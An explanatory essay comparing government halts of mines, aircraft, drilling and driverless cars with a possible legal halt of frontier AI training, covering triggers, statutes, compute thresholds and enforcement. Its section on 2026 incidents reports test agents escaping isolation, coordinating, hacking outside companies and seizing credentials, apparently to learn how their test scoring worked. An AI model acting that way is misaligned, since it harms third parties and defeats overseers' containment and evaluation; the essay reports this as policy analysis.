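# How halting frontier AI training differs from halting a physical industry

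## What is stopped when an industry is halted, and what would be stopped in AI training?

A halt is a government order that stops work in an industry, or in a large part of one. Governments have closed mines, grounded aircraft and suspended oil drilling in this way. A halt lasts for a set time or until certain conditions hold, and the government decides when it ends. In a voluntary pause, a company chooses to stop and can start again whenever it likes.

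Since 2023 people in and around the AI industry have asked for something similar for frontier training, the computation that produces the most capable AI models of the day. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. Thousands of people signed, but no pause followed, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes. Brookings, a Washington think tank, replied to the letter with *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, which set out several objections that critics still raise. The demand came back in July 2026, when 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of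 automated AI development". The legal scholar Oren Perez treats their statement as part of the background to *The Law of Stop* (2026).

Supporters of a halt cite the halting of mines, aircraft and oil wells as precedents. Critics answer that training a model is too unlike digging or flying for those precedents to apply.

### The parts of a halt

Perez analyses any stop by asking what operators can physically interrupt, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. He treats the return to service as a further stage with its own legal questions. A slightly different, five-part division makes it easier to compare industries, and the 2013 grounding of the Boeing 787 airliner illustrates most of it.

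The trigger is the event or finding that leads a government to act. For the 787, it was two lithium-ion battery incidents in January 2013.

The legal basis is the statute, permit or licence condition under which the government gives the order. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounds aircraft under emergency powers granted by Congress, without having to win a court case first.

A halt usually stops only part of an industry. The FAA grounded one type of aircraft, and airlines kept flying the rest of their fleets. Some work may also have to continue for safety. Perez points out that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent.

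The government inspects operators to find out whether they are obeying. Grounding airliners requires little inspection because a plane in the air is easy to see, but activity in a tunnel or a sealed building requires more. The literature on AI agreements uses the term "verification" for checks by an outside party.

The conditions for restart determine when work may resume. The FAA let the 787 fly again once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. It set no date in advance and did not wait for the accident investigation to finish.

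### Two kinds of halt

Governments sometimes halt an activity because it is dangerous. Examples include the groundings of the Boeing 787 and, after two crashes, the 737 MAX, and the 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Lists of precedents often mix these halts with wartime closures, which had a different purpose.

In January 1918, the US Fuel Administrator Harry Garfield closed most factories east of the Mississippi for five days and then on Mondays, to relieve the railways and free coal for the ports and the military, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. He issued the order minutes after the Senate had asked him to wait, according to Omaha Daily Bee's *Fuel Conservation Order in Effect Despite Request of U. S. Senate* (1918). In October 1942, the War Production Board gave non-essential gold mines 60 days to cease operations,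 hoping to save equipment and move skilled miners to copper and other metals. The number who moved was disappointingly small, according to the Supreme Court's later account, which FindLaw reproduces. *The Auto Industry Goes to War* reports that American carmakers stopped making cars from February 1942 until October 1945, while their plants produced tanks, aircraft and ammunition.

The government did not claim that the industry was harmful in any of these cases, so the wartime closures offer no guidance on how much danger justifies a stop. They are better evidence about legal power, since they show a government closing harmless businesses at short notice. The War Production Board wanted miners and machines to move to other work, and it counted the halt as a partial success when they did. Someone who wants to halt AI training, by contrast, has to worry about where the chips go next.

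### How a frontier model comes about

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training means searching for good values for the weights. It takes place in data centres, on specialised chips that perform a huge number of multiplications in parallel and exchange results over fast links.

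Pretraining is the first stage and usually the longest. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model predicts what comes next. The program then compares the prediction with the actual continuation and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this step across trillions of words, and increasingly across images, sound and code.

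Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software, and a test program or another model scores the results. The training program then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model has to generate its attempts before they can be scored, so a good part of the computation in this stage closely resembles inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests or do work.

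Chips fail often in a cluster of this size, so engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume. The finished weights are also files that anyone with access can copy.

A large training run also comes at the end of a longer process. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas describes smaller experiments as essential before a company commits to a long and costly pretraining run. The company wants to know that its method works before it spends the money. A government that stopped only the large run would not stop these experiments.

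The usual measure of size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

total compute = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training

Training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Its largest reported estimate is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4. Developers seldom publish such figures, so a later model may well have used more. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

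Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of the GPT-4 period, can plausibly sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days and would repeat GPT-4's training run in about six days. Twice as many chips would halve the time. Developers have both added chips and lengthened runs, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

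### What an order would have to name

Closing a mine stops the mining, but halting AI training would stop only one use of chips that have other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers devote to research, training and inference, which all use the same kind of chip. Developers also may not own the chips they train on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, and notes that some of them mainly rent their compute from other companies.

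In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite an Epoch AI figure of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres, and expect that number to double roughly every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A halt on frontier training would therefore apply to some of the work of a few companies, on some of the world's AI chips.

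An order to halt AI training would have to define the work it covers. The 2023 letter defined it by capability ("more powerful than GPT-4"), which nobody can measure before the system exists. Brookings asked at the time what metric would determine a system's size, who would measure it, and whether the ban would cover related research that might make powerful systems possible with less training.

Later proposals mostly define the limit on training in FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on a 2025 draft international agreement, describes a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and monitor chips to check that nobody uses them for such runs. States also track chip production to ensure that new chips go only to monitored data centres, and they restrict research that would undermine the threshold, including work on training across scattered sites. The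 regime covers much more than training because a threshold alone would become less effective as methods improved.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also use a threshold on pretraining compute, which they acknowledge is a proxy for risk. They chose it partly because compliance would be feasible to check. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and ask each data centre to account for its chip-hours. They add that future agreements may have to cover inference or the stages after pretraining. The growth of RL makes this important, because a company can keep improving an existing model by RL without breaking a rule that counts only pretraining.

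### Five claimed differences

The objections to the comparison come from several places, and their authors do not all have the same kind of halt in mind.

Perez finds that courts and agencies order stops mostly after an incident, whereas the catastrophe that advocates of an AI halt fear has not happened. Brookings argued in 2023 that no federal or state body in the United States had clear authority to impose a moratorium on training. It also argued that the uranium and centrifuges needed for nuclear weapons are hard to obtain and have few uses, while the data and computing power needed for AI are easy to obtain and have almost limitless permitted uses. The claim about uses has held up better than the claim about availability, at least for frontier training. Scher and Thiergart describe the supply chain for AI chips as narrow and suitable for monitoring.

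*The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that AI development can relocate faster than a physical industry because it is decentralised and based on software. Rivalry between states also complicates a halt. Brookings warned that a moratorium in the United States would not bind anyone abroad and would make the country lose its advantage. More recently, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the American lead over China at about seven months and argued that even a short lead gives the country time to strengthen its defences. That article is about chip exports, but the same reasoning applies to a halt.

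The table gives each difference as critics would put it. The last column shows where it would matter if it were true.

| Claimed difference | Physical industry | AI training | Bears on justification, legal power or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident has already caused visible harm | The harm is speculative, and no accident has triggered a halt | Justification; also legal power, where a statute requires a finding of danger |
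| Licence | Operators hold permits that a regulator can suspend | Developers need no licence to start a run | Legal power |
| Mobility | Mines and wells stay where they are | Code and weights travel as files, and a run can move to another data centre | Enforcement |
| National security | Stopping seldom helps a rival state | Stopping could cost a country its lead | Justification |
| Repurposing | An idle mine or grounded aircraft has few other uses | Idle chips can quietly do other work, permitted or not | Enforcement |

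For each row, we need to check whether the difference is real, given how physical halts actually went, and if so, whether it changes whether a government can justify, order, or enforce a halt.

These last three questions have separate answers. A government can have the power to stop an industry but fail to justify a particular order, as the Interior Department did in 2010, when a federal court blocked its first drilling moratorium. It can have a sound reason but no statute to act under, or have both and be unable to tell whether anyone obeys. If chips turn out to be easy to hide, for instance, a halt would be hard to enforce, but that wouldn't change how dangerous the training is.

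A halt on AI training should be compared with physical halts as they actually happened. Those had exemptions and defeats in court, and they sometimes missed their aims, as the gold-mine closure did with its miners. A flaw that both kinds of halt share is not a difference between them.

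## Does a halt need an accident first?

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people. The Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling while oil was still pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. Critics of an AI halt say governments act on visible harm like this, whereas the gravest harms people fear from AI have only been forecast.

Critics who say a halt needs an accident first could mean that governments rarely find the will to act before a disaster, that they have no good grounds to, or that the law forbids it. The drilling case is a good test of the legal claim, because the government could cite a terrible accident and still lost in court.

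### The drilling moratorium in court

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and sank two days later. President Obama gave the Interior Department 30 days to report on what further precautions offshore drilling needed, and the department delivered its report on 27 May. The next day Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells in the Gulf and the Pacific for six months. His order halted work on 33 wells, and the department stopped considering permits for others.

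Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply vessels for the rigs, sued in June with about 40 other companies. On 22 June a federal district judge in Louisiana blocked the moratorium with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues.

The statute that governs offshore drilling lets the department suspend an activity that poses a threat of serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment, even if no accident has happened. Feldman (2010), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, did not dispute this. He objected under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency has to show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. In his view, the evidence concerned one rig and one company, but the order covered everyone.

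He listed gaps in the department's report. It did not analyse the danger from the 33 other rigs, most of which had passed a government inspection after the explosion. It discussed the extra risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the moratorium began at 500 feet. It did not estimate how long the new safety measures would take, so it did not explain why the stop should last six months. The department had apparently not considered suspending individual rigs until they met the new rules, although its own regulations allowed that. The report's summary also implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, but five of them said publicly that they disagreed with it.

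Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest, a lawyer quoted in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, replied that if a 747 crashed, it would be reasonable to ground the fleet until investigators found the cause. Aviation partly supports both of them, because aircraft of one type share parts and software, so a defect in one is evidence about the rest of that type but not about other airliners. Nobody had shown that the 33 rigs shared a fault with the Deepwater Horizon, but nobody yet knew why that rig had failed, and some environmentalists thought this was reason enough to stop. In NRDC's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, David Pettit called further drilling without those answers an "unnecessary peril".

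The injunction did not bring drilling back. The government asked the Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, to suspend it, and the court refused on 8 July, as ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010) records. Four days later the department withdrew its May order and issued a new one. Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, describes the second order as the same "in scope and substance" but with a fuller explanation and much more evidence. The department pointed to 618 new documents, but Feldman doubted that they had shaped the decision, since nearly everything in the new order already appeared in material available in May. He never ruled on whether the second order was lawful. The companies' complaint did not cover it, and the department lifted it on 12 October, a few weeks early.

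Feldman held the department in contempt for evading his injunction and awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs. The Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt ruling in 2013. Southwick wrote for the majority that the injunction was based on the department's failure to explain the moratorium, and that it had not forbidden a new moratorium or even an identical one. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, warning that the ruling might encourage others to find creative ways around court orders. The companies had also argued that the department had no power under the statute to stop all deepwater drilling for six months. No court decided that question, and Southwick noted that the case would have been very different if the injunction had been issued on that ground.

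In practice, then, the legal obstacle was a thin explanation, and the department replaced it with a thicker one in 20 days.

### What a court would ask about models not yet trained

Suppose that Congress had given an agency the power to suspend AI training on finding a serious threat, and that the agency stopped every run above 10²⁶ FLOP for six months. A judge who reasoned as Feldman did would ask why the threshold was 10²⁶ rather than 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, as Feldman asked why deep water began at 500 feet. The agency would have to name the safeguards that developers were to build during the six months and say roughly how long they would take. If the order followed a failure at one company, the agency would need evidence that the others had the same weakness, or at least a good explanation of why it could not tell. It would also have to explain why a narrower order wouldn't be enough, such as one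 that stopped only the developers that failed a security inspection, or one that allowed training but banned tests on machines connected to the internet.

An inspector can examine a rig's equipment before drilling starts, but there is no model to examine before a training run. The agency could still examine the developer's previous models, how quickly they had improved, the security of the data centre, and the methods used to contain models during tests. That evidence would support findings about the developer and an informed guess about the model. No court has said whether that would be enough to justify a halt.

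An agency's forecast of harm might be enough to justify a halt. Judges are supposed to review agencies narrowly, and Feldman accepted that a suspension based on a rational reading of the evidence could outweigh the harm to business. The rule against speculative injury in his opinion applies to the party asking for an injunction, which in an AI case would be the company. The agency would face a looser test, which is to give a reasoned explanation for its forecast. Feldman's ruling was also preliminary, and other courts do not have to follow a single district judge.

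### Stops that came before a disaster

Three earlier cases show what authorities have done with little or no harm behind them.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not have in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg's group acknowledged that the danger was only potential and that hardly any experimental data existed. Scientists largely complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to replace the moratorium with containment rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The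 National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 for the research it funded.

People often cite scientists' voluntary 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA research as a precedent for halting AI, but no government ordered it, so there was nothing for a court to review. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set a closer precedent in July 1976, when it voted for a three-month moratorium on the higher-risk recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT, although nobody had fallen ill from the research. A panel of residents studied the matter, and the council later extended the moratorium, then replaced it with a local ordinance in early 1977.

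In October 2014 the US government paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, known as gain-of-function research. It also asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The government cited recent safety lapses at federal laboratories. That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. None of the lapses involved a gain-of-function experiment, and nobody became ill. But the lapses showed that good laboratories make mistakes, and supporters of a pause argued that a similar mistake with a worse virus would do more harm. NIH later exempted several projects, and the government ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new review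 procedure.

The government could do this easily because it was withholding its own money. It did not have to convince a judge that any given experiment was dangerous, but it had no control over privately funded work. Frontier AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so withholding government funding would have little effect on them.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month shutdown of Germany's seven oldest reactors, even though a tsunami like that does not threaten Germany. State regulators ordered the shutdowns under a clause of the Atomic Energy Act that allows them to stop a plant that poses a danger. RWE, the owner of the Biblis plant in Hesse, sued. In 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court held the Biblis order unlawful because the regulator had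 not given RWE a hearing or established that the plant met the conditions in the statute.

By then parliament had permanently closed those seven reactors and one other, through a law it passed in the summer of 2011. The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the law in 2016, although it required compensation for some of the owners' losses. The court held that parliament could treat Fukushima as a reason to speed up the exit from nuclear power even without new findings about the danger of German plants.

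So the same foreign accident was enough to justify action by a legislature but not by a regulator. American law is similar in one respect, because the Administrative Procedure Act binds agencies but not Congress. If a halt on AI training has to rest on a forecast, a statute imposing it directly would be safer in court than an agency order issued under a general power to deal with dangers.

### The incidents of 2026

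There is now some evidence besides the forecasts. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. It ran about 1,200 agents, models set up to carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Outside investigators concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the program scoring their test worked.

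Other companies then disclosed break-ins by their models. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had hacked a company after an outside tester misconfigured an exercise. Google reported in September that Gemini had got into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords. It disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, four models had reached outside systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model, given an impossible test task, found a stored password, took administrator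 control of another organisation's system and accessed someone's personal data.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt no one and cost little. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over much of the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers this as a judgement and gives no calculation.

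These events look much more like the laboratory lapses of 2014 than like the Deepwater Horizon. Containment failed at several leading companies, with minor consequences, and the argument for acting depends on what the same failure would do with a more dangerous model. These events weaken the claim that the danger is purely speculative. The known break-ins happened while companies were testing models, often on machines that should have been offline, so an agency could easily use them to justify an order stopping such tests until the containment was fixed. It would have more trouble using them to justify a halt on pretraining at every company, and would probably have to argue that containment will keep failing as models improve.

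The strongest government order of the year came before the July attack. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both for all users, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). Perez writes that the government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that no one had shown harm. The company restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method.

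A government has already interrupted the use of a frontier model based on a forecast, three days after the model's public release, but it did not interrupt training.

The American response to the later incidents has mostly been proposals. A draft executive order would have set up a self-regulatory body for the leading developers, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it stalled. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a new caucus in the House of Representatives that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents, and a bill under revision that would widen the duty to report them. Their survey mentions a power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models only as a recommendation from a business leaders' group. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer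 frenar el ritmo*, Amodei proposed in November that regulators be able to block the training as well as the deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. Several companies paused some of their own training during the year. As of 1 December 2026, there were no public reports of any government ordering a halt to frontier training.

### How often harm leads to a stop

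A serious accident would not necessarily lead to a halt. Perez went through the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses from AI systems in use, as it stood in May 2026. He recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system in 1,400 incidents, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way.

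Perez defines a stop strictly. In 2016, a shopping-mall security robot knocked into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already over. A grounding after a crash can count, since it interrupts a continuing danger. Of the 241 stops he found, companies decided on 76 themselves, agencies or executives ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. Governments and courts together stopped the system in about 8% of all the incidents he studied.

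Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident in the first round of coding, and Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed in advance. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but most incidents fell into a single category, so two coders would often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46. They agreed in only 60% of cases on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez also checked 24 of the harder incidents on which both models had agreed, and changed the classification of 5.

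The database is biased toward failures that someone reported, so a system that somebody quietly switched off in time is less likely to appear. The true share of dangerous systems that get stopped could therefore be higher than 20%. The incidents also concern systems in use, and most involve harms such as deepfakes, defamation and biased decisions. They provide little evidence of how a government would respond to a disaster that killed many people, or to a danger that arose during training.

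Stops occurred in 32% of the incidents involving agents that acted with little supervision, against 18% for systems that did not act on their own. Perez warns that this classification is his least reliable. If the pattern is real, regulators and companies are more likely to stop the kind of system behind the 2026 break-ins, though they still don't in most cases.

### Weighing a forecast against a cost

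A government that acts before a disaster has to compare a certain cost with an uncertain loss. In the simplest version, a halt is worth its cost C if

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of the disaster if nobody halts anything, L is the loss it would cause, and r is the share of the risk that the halt removes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt costs $50 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. Then L × r is $1 trillion, and the halt is worthwhile if p is above 5%. The table keeps the cost of the halt at $50 billion and varies the other figures.

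| Loss (L) | Share of risk removed (r) | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 0.5 | 1% |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 | 5% |
| $10 trillion | 0.01 | 50% |
| $500 billion | 0.1 | 100%, so the halt never pays |

The last row describes damage roughly on the scale of the internet takeover that Amodei fears. On these figures, damage of that kind would not justify a $50 billion halt unless the halt removed far more than a tenth of the risk. The case for halting all frontier training therefore depends on the risk of much larger disasters, for which the evidence is weaker.

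Two people who accept the same C and L can still disagree completely, because most of the argument is about p and r. With drilling, a regulator could start from a record of past blowouts. Feldman read the government's report as showing only about three since 1969, none in the Gulf. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so estimates of p depend on how far one extrapolates from incidents like those of 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating the risk as a roll of the dice, because it depends on what developers and governments do. That is a fair criticism of a fixed p, and it makes r more important, because r measures how much one choice would change the outcome.

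The value of r depends on how people use the time a halt gives them. A halt that ended with the same models and safeguards would only delay the danger. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He now believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. He still rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. If others carried on during a halt, r would be close to zero, and it could even be negative if less careful developers took the lead.

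The precautionary case is that some losses leave no chance to learn from them. Airlines could fix the 787's battery and fly again. If the first serious AI accident is unrecoverable, a rule that requires an accident before a halt will take effect too late. On this view, a government should act even when the probability p is small if the loss L is large and irreversible, and those who want to continue should bear the burden of proof.

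One objection is that this argument would justify halting almost anything. If the possible loss can be as large as anyone imagines, any probability above zero is enough, and someone can describe how most new technologies might lead to ruin. The same argument also counts against a halt, which could itself cause irreversible losses by delaying cures for diseases that kill millions or leaving the world without tools it needs against some other catastrophe.

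I think the reply defeats precaution as a general rule but leaves room for acting on a well-supported forecast. Berg and his colleagues named two kinds of experiment and explained how each could go wrong. The officials who stopped gain-of-function funding could point to actual laboratory lapses. An AI halt could meet a similar standard if the government explained how a disaster could happen, showed that milder failures had already occurred along that path, and said what developers would have to fix before training resumed. The 2026 break-ins help meet the first two conditions for loss of control over agents. They help much less with other feared harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, which would need separate evidence.

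## What can a government suspend when training needs no licence?

A government needs legal authority to order a halt, even when it has good grounds for one. When regulators stopped the Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise's driverless cars, the companies held permits, and the regulators already had rules for dealing with permit holders. An AI company needs no permit to train a model, so critics conclude that a government would have nothing to suspend.

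### The 737 MAX

An airliner cannot legally carry passengers in the United States until the FAA has approved its design, the individual aircraft and the airline. So when a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia, the FAA already knew which aircraft shared the design and which airlines flew them. US airlines had a little over 70 of these aircraft.

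The FAA was nevertheless among the last to act. China and Indonesia grounded their MAX aircraft on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found no systemic performance problems and no basis for a grounding. Canada acted on the morning of 13 March, after satellite tracking suggested the two flights had followed similar paths. The FAA issued its own order that afternoon, citing the tracking data and new evidence from the wreckage.

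The FAA used an emergency power in the federal aviation statute, which lets it issue an order immediately, with or without notice, if its head believes that an emergency affects air safety. The agency must then begin a formal proceeding at once. A company can challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but it has to obey in the meantime unless the court suspends the order.

The order barred American airlines from flying the 737-8 and 737-9, the versions then in service, and barred everyone else from flying them in US territory. Operators could ask for special permits to move aircraft for storage or repair.

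On 18 November 2020, after 20 months, the FAA lifted the order and issued a directive that listed what operators had to do before flying again. The original flight-control software could push the nose down repeatedly because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing's new version compared two sensors and acted only once per event. Operators had to install it along with new display software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and test-fly each aircraft. Pilots needed new simulator training. European regulators did their own review and allowed flights again in January 2021.

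The FAA ordered the halt under the emergency statute, without suspending Boeing's design certificate or any airline's licence. But the certificates and licences made the halt quick to carry out, because they had given the FAA a list of operators and years of technical data. An airline that defied the order risked losing its right to fly at all, and Boeing could not change the software without the FAA's approval. An AI agency would start without these records or this leverage, and might not know that a training run had begun.

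Licensing did not make the aircraft safe, though. The FAA had certified the MAX in 2017 with the faulty software on board.

### Cruise's driverless cars

California's suspension of Cruise is a closer parallel to halting AI, because the state was stopping software. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

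California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or operate cars with nobody at the wheel. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits immediately, with no end date. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because the company had not at first shown officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The company could still test cars with a safety driver, and its rival Waymo kept its permits and continued operating.

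The suspension applied only in California. Cruise also ran driverless cars in Texas, which required no comparable permit at the time. Those cars stopped two days later because Cruise voluntarily paused its driverless service nationwide. Cruise never got its Californian driverless permits back, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The finding about misrepresentation could be useful for AI because a regulator that relies on it only has to show that the company withheld something it had a duty to disclose. It does not have to prove a forecast of catastrophe. But Google held no permit that anyone could suspend for its late disclosure of Gemini's break-ins.

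### Stopping a plant without suspending a licence

Governments can also stop work at industrial sites without touching a permit. The powers below apply whether or not the operator holds one.

| Law | What the authority must find | Who stops the work | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 13 | A danger likely to cause death or serious harm before ordinary enforcement can remove it | A federal court, at the Labor Department's request | An order made without notice to the employer lasts at most five days |
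| US Mine Safety and Health Act, section 107 | An imminent danger | A federal inspector, on the spot | Covers the affected area until the danger has passed |
| US Clean Air Act, section 303 | Pollution that presents an imminent and substantial danger to health, welfare or the environment | A federal court, or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if a lawsuit would be too slow | An EPA order lasts up to 60 days, or longer if the agency sues in that time |
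| EU Seveso III Directive, Article 19 | Serious deficiencies in the operator's measures against major accidents | The national authority | The operator can appeal |

In May 2021 the EPA used section 303 to order the Limetree Bay refinery on St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, to pause all operations for up to 60 days. Repeated accidents there had showered nearby homes with oil droplets. The company had suspended work a couple of days before the order, and in June it announced that it would close the plant indefinitely.

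Under workplace safety law, a court can order most people out of a site but let some stay to shut a process down safely or to keep a continuous process ready to resume. An order to halt AI training would need a similar exception for the engineers who save checkpoints and keep the weights secure.

As they stand, none of the American powers would work against a training run. Workplace law protects people at a place of employment, and section 303 of the Clean Air Act requires pollution. A model that broke into other companies' computers would be neither a workplace danger nor pollution. A lawyer could perhaps use the Act against a data centre's generators, but the order would then have to address their emissions.

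The Seveso directive is the most promising model for AI. Named after an Italian town contaminated by a chemical release in 1976, it applies to sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine has to notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes it also has to submit a safety report. Even if nobody has been hurt, the authority must prohibit use of the site, or the dangerous part of it, if the operator's precautions are seriously deficient, and it may do so if the operator fails to submit the required documents on time.

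A comparable AI law could set its thresholds in FLOP. A developer planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would notify an agency and submit a safety report, and the agency would have to stop the run if the safeguards were seriously deficient. The notices and reports would give the agency the list of operators and the technical information that aviation regulators get from certificates.

A power to halt training under a law like Seveso would still be weaker than a licence in one way, because developers could go ahead unless the regulator objected, instead of having to wait for its approval. An agency with too few staff would therefore let dangerous runs proceed by default. The more basic gap is that no statute grants a power to halt training. Congress or another legislature could create that power without first creating a licence.

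### What AI law reaches in December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It tells agencies to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Semafor reported that officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the document.

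Section 3(c) bars reading the order's section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. This limit applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already have by law. An executive order also cannot stop Congress from creating a licence. The order therefore neither forbids a halt nor gives anyone the power to order one. Its voluntary tests can cover a model under development, though the schedule for access depends on the model's release.

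The government has still been able to delay a release by asking. Perez recounts that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, though under protest. The government's leverage came from voluntary testing agreements, which began with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and had extended to Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026. The Commerce Department's June export-control directive against Anthropic was compulsory, but it concerned access to finished models.

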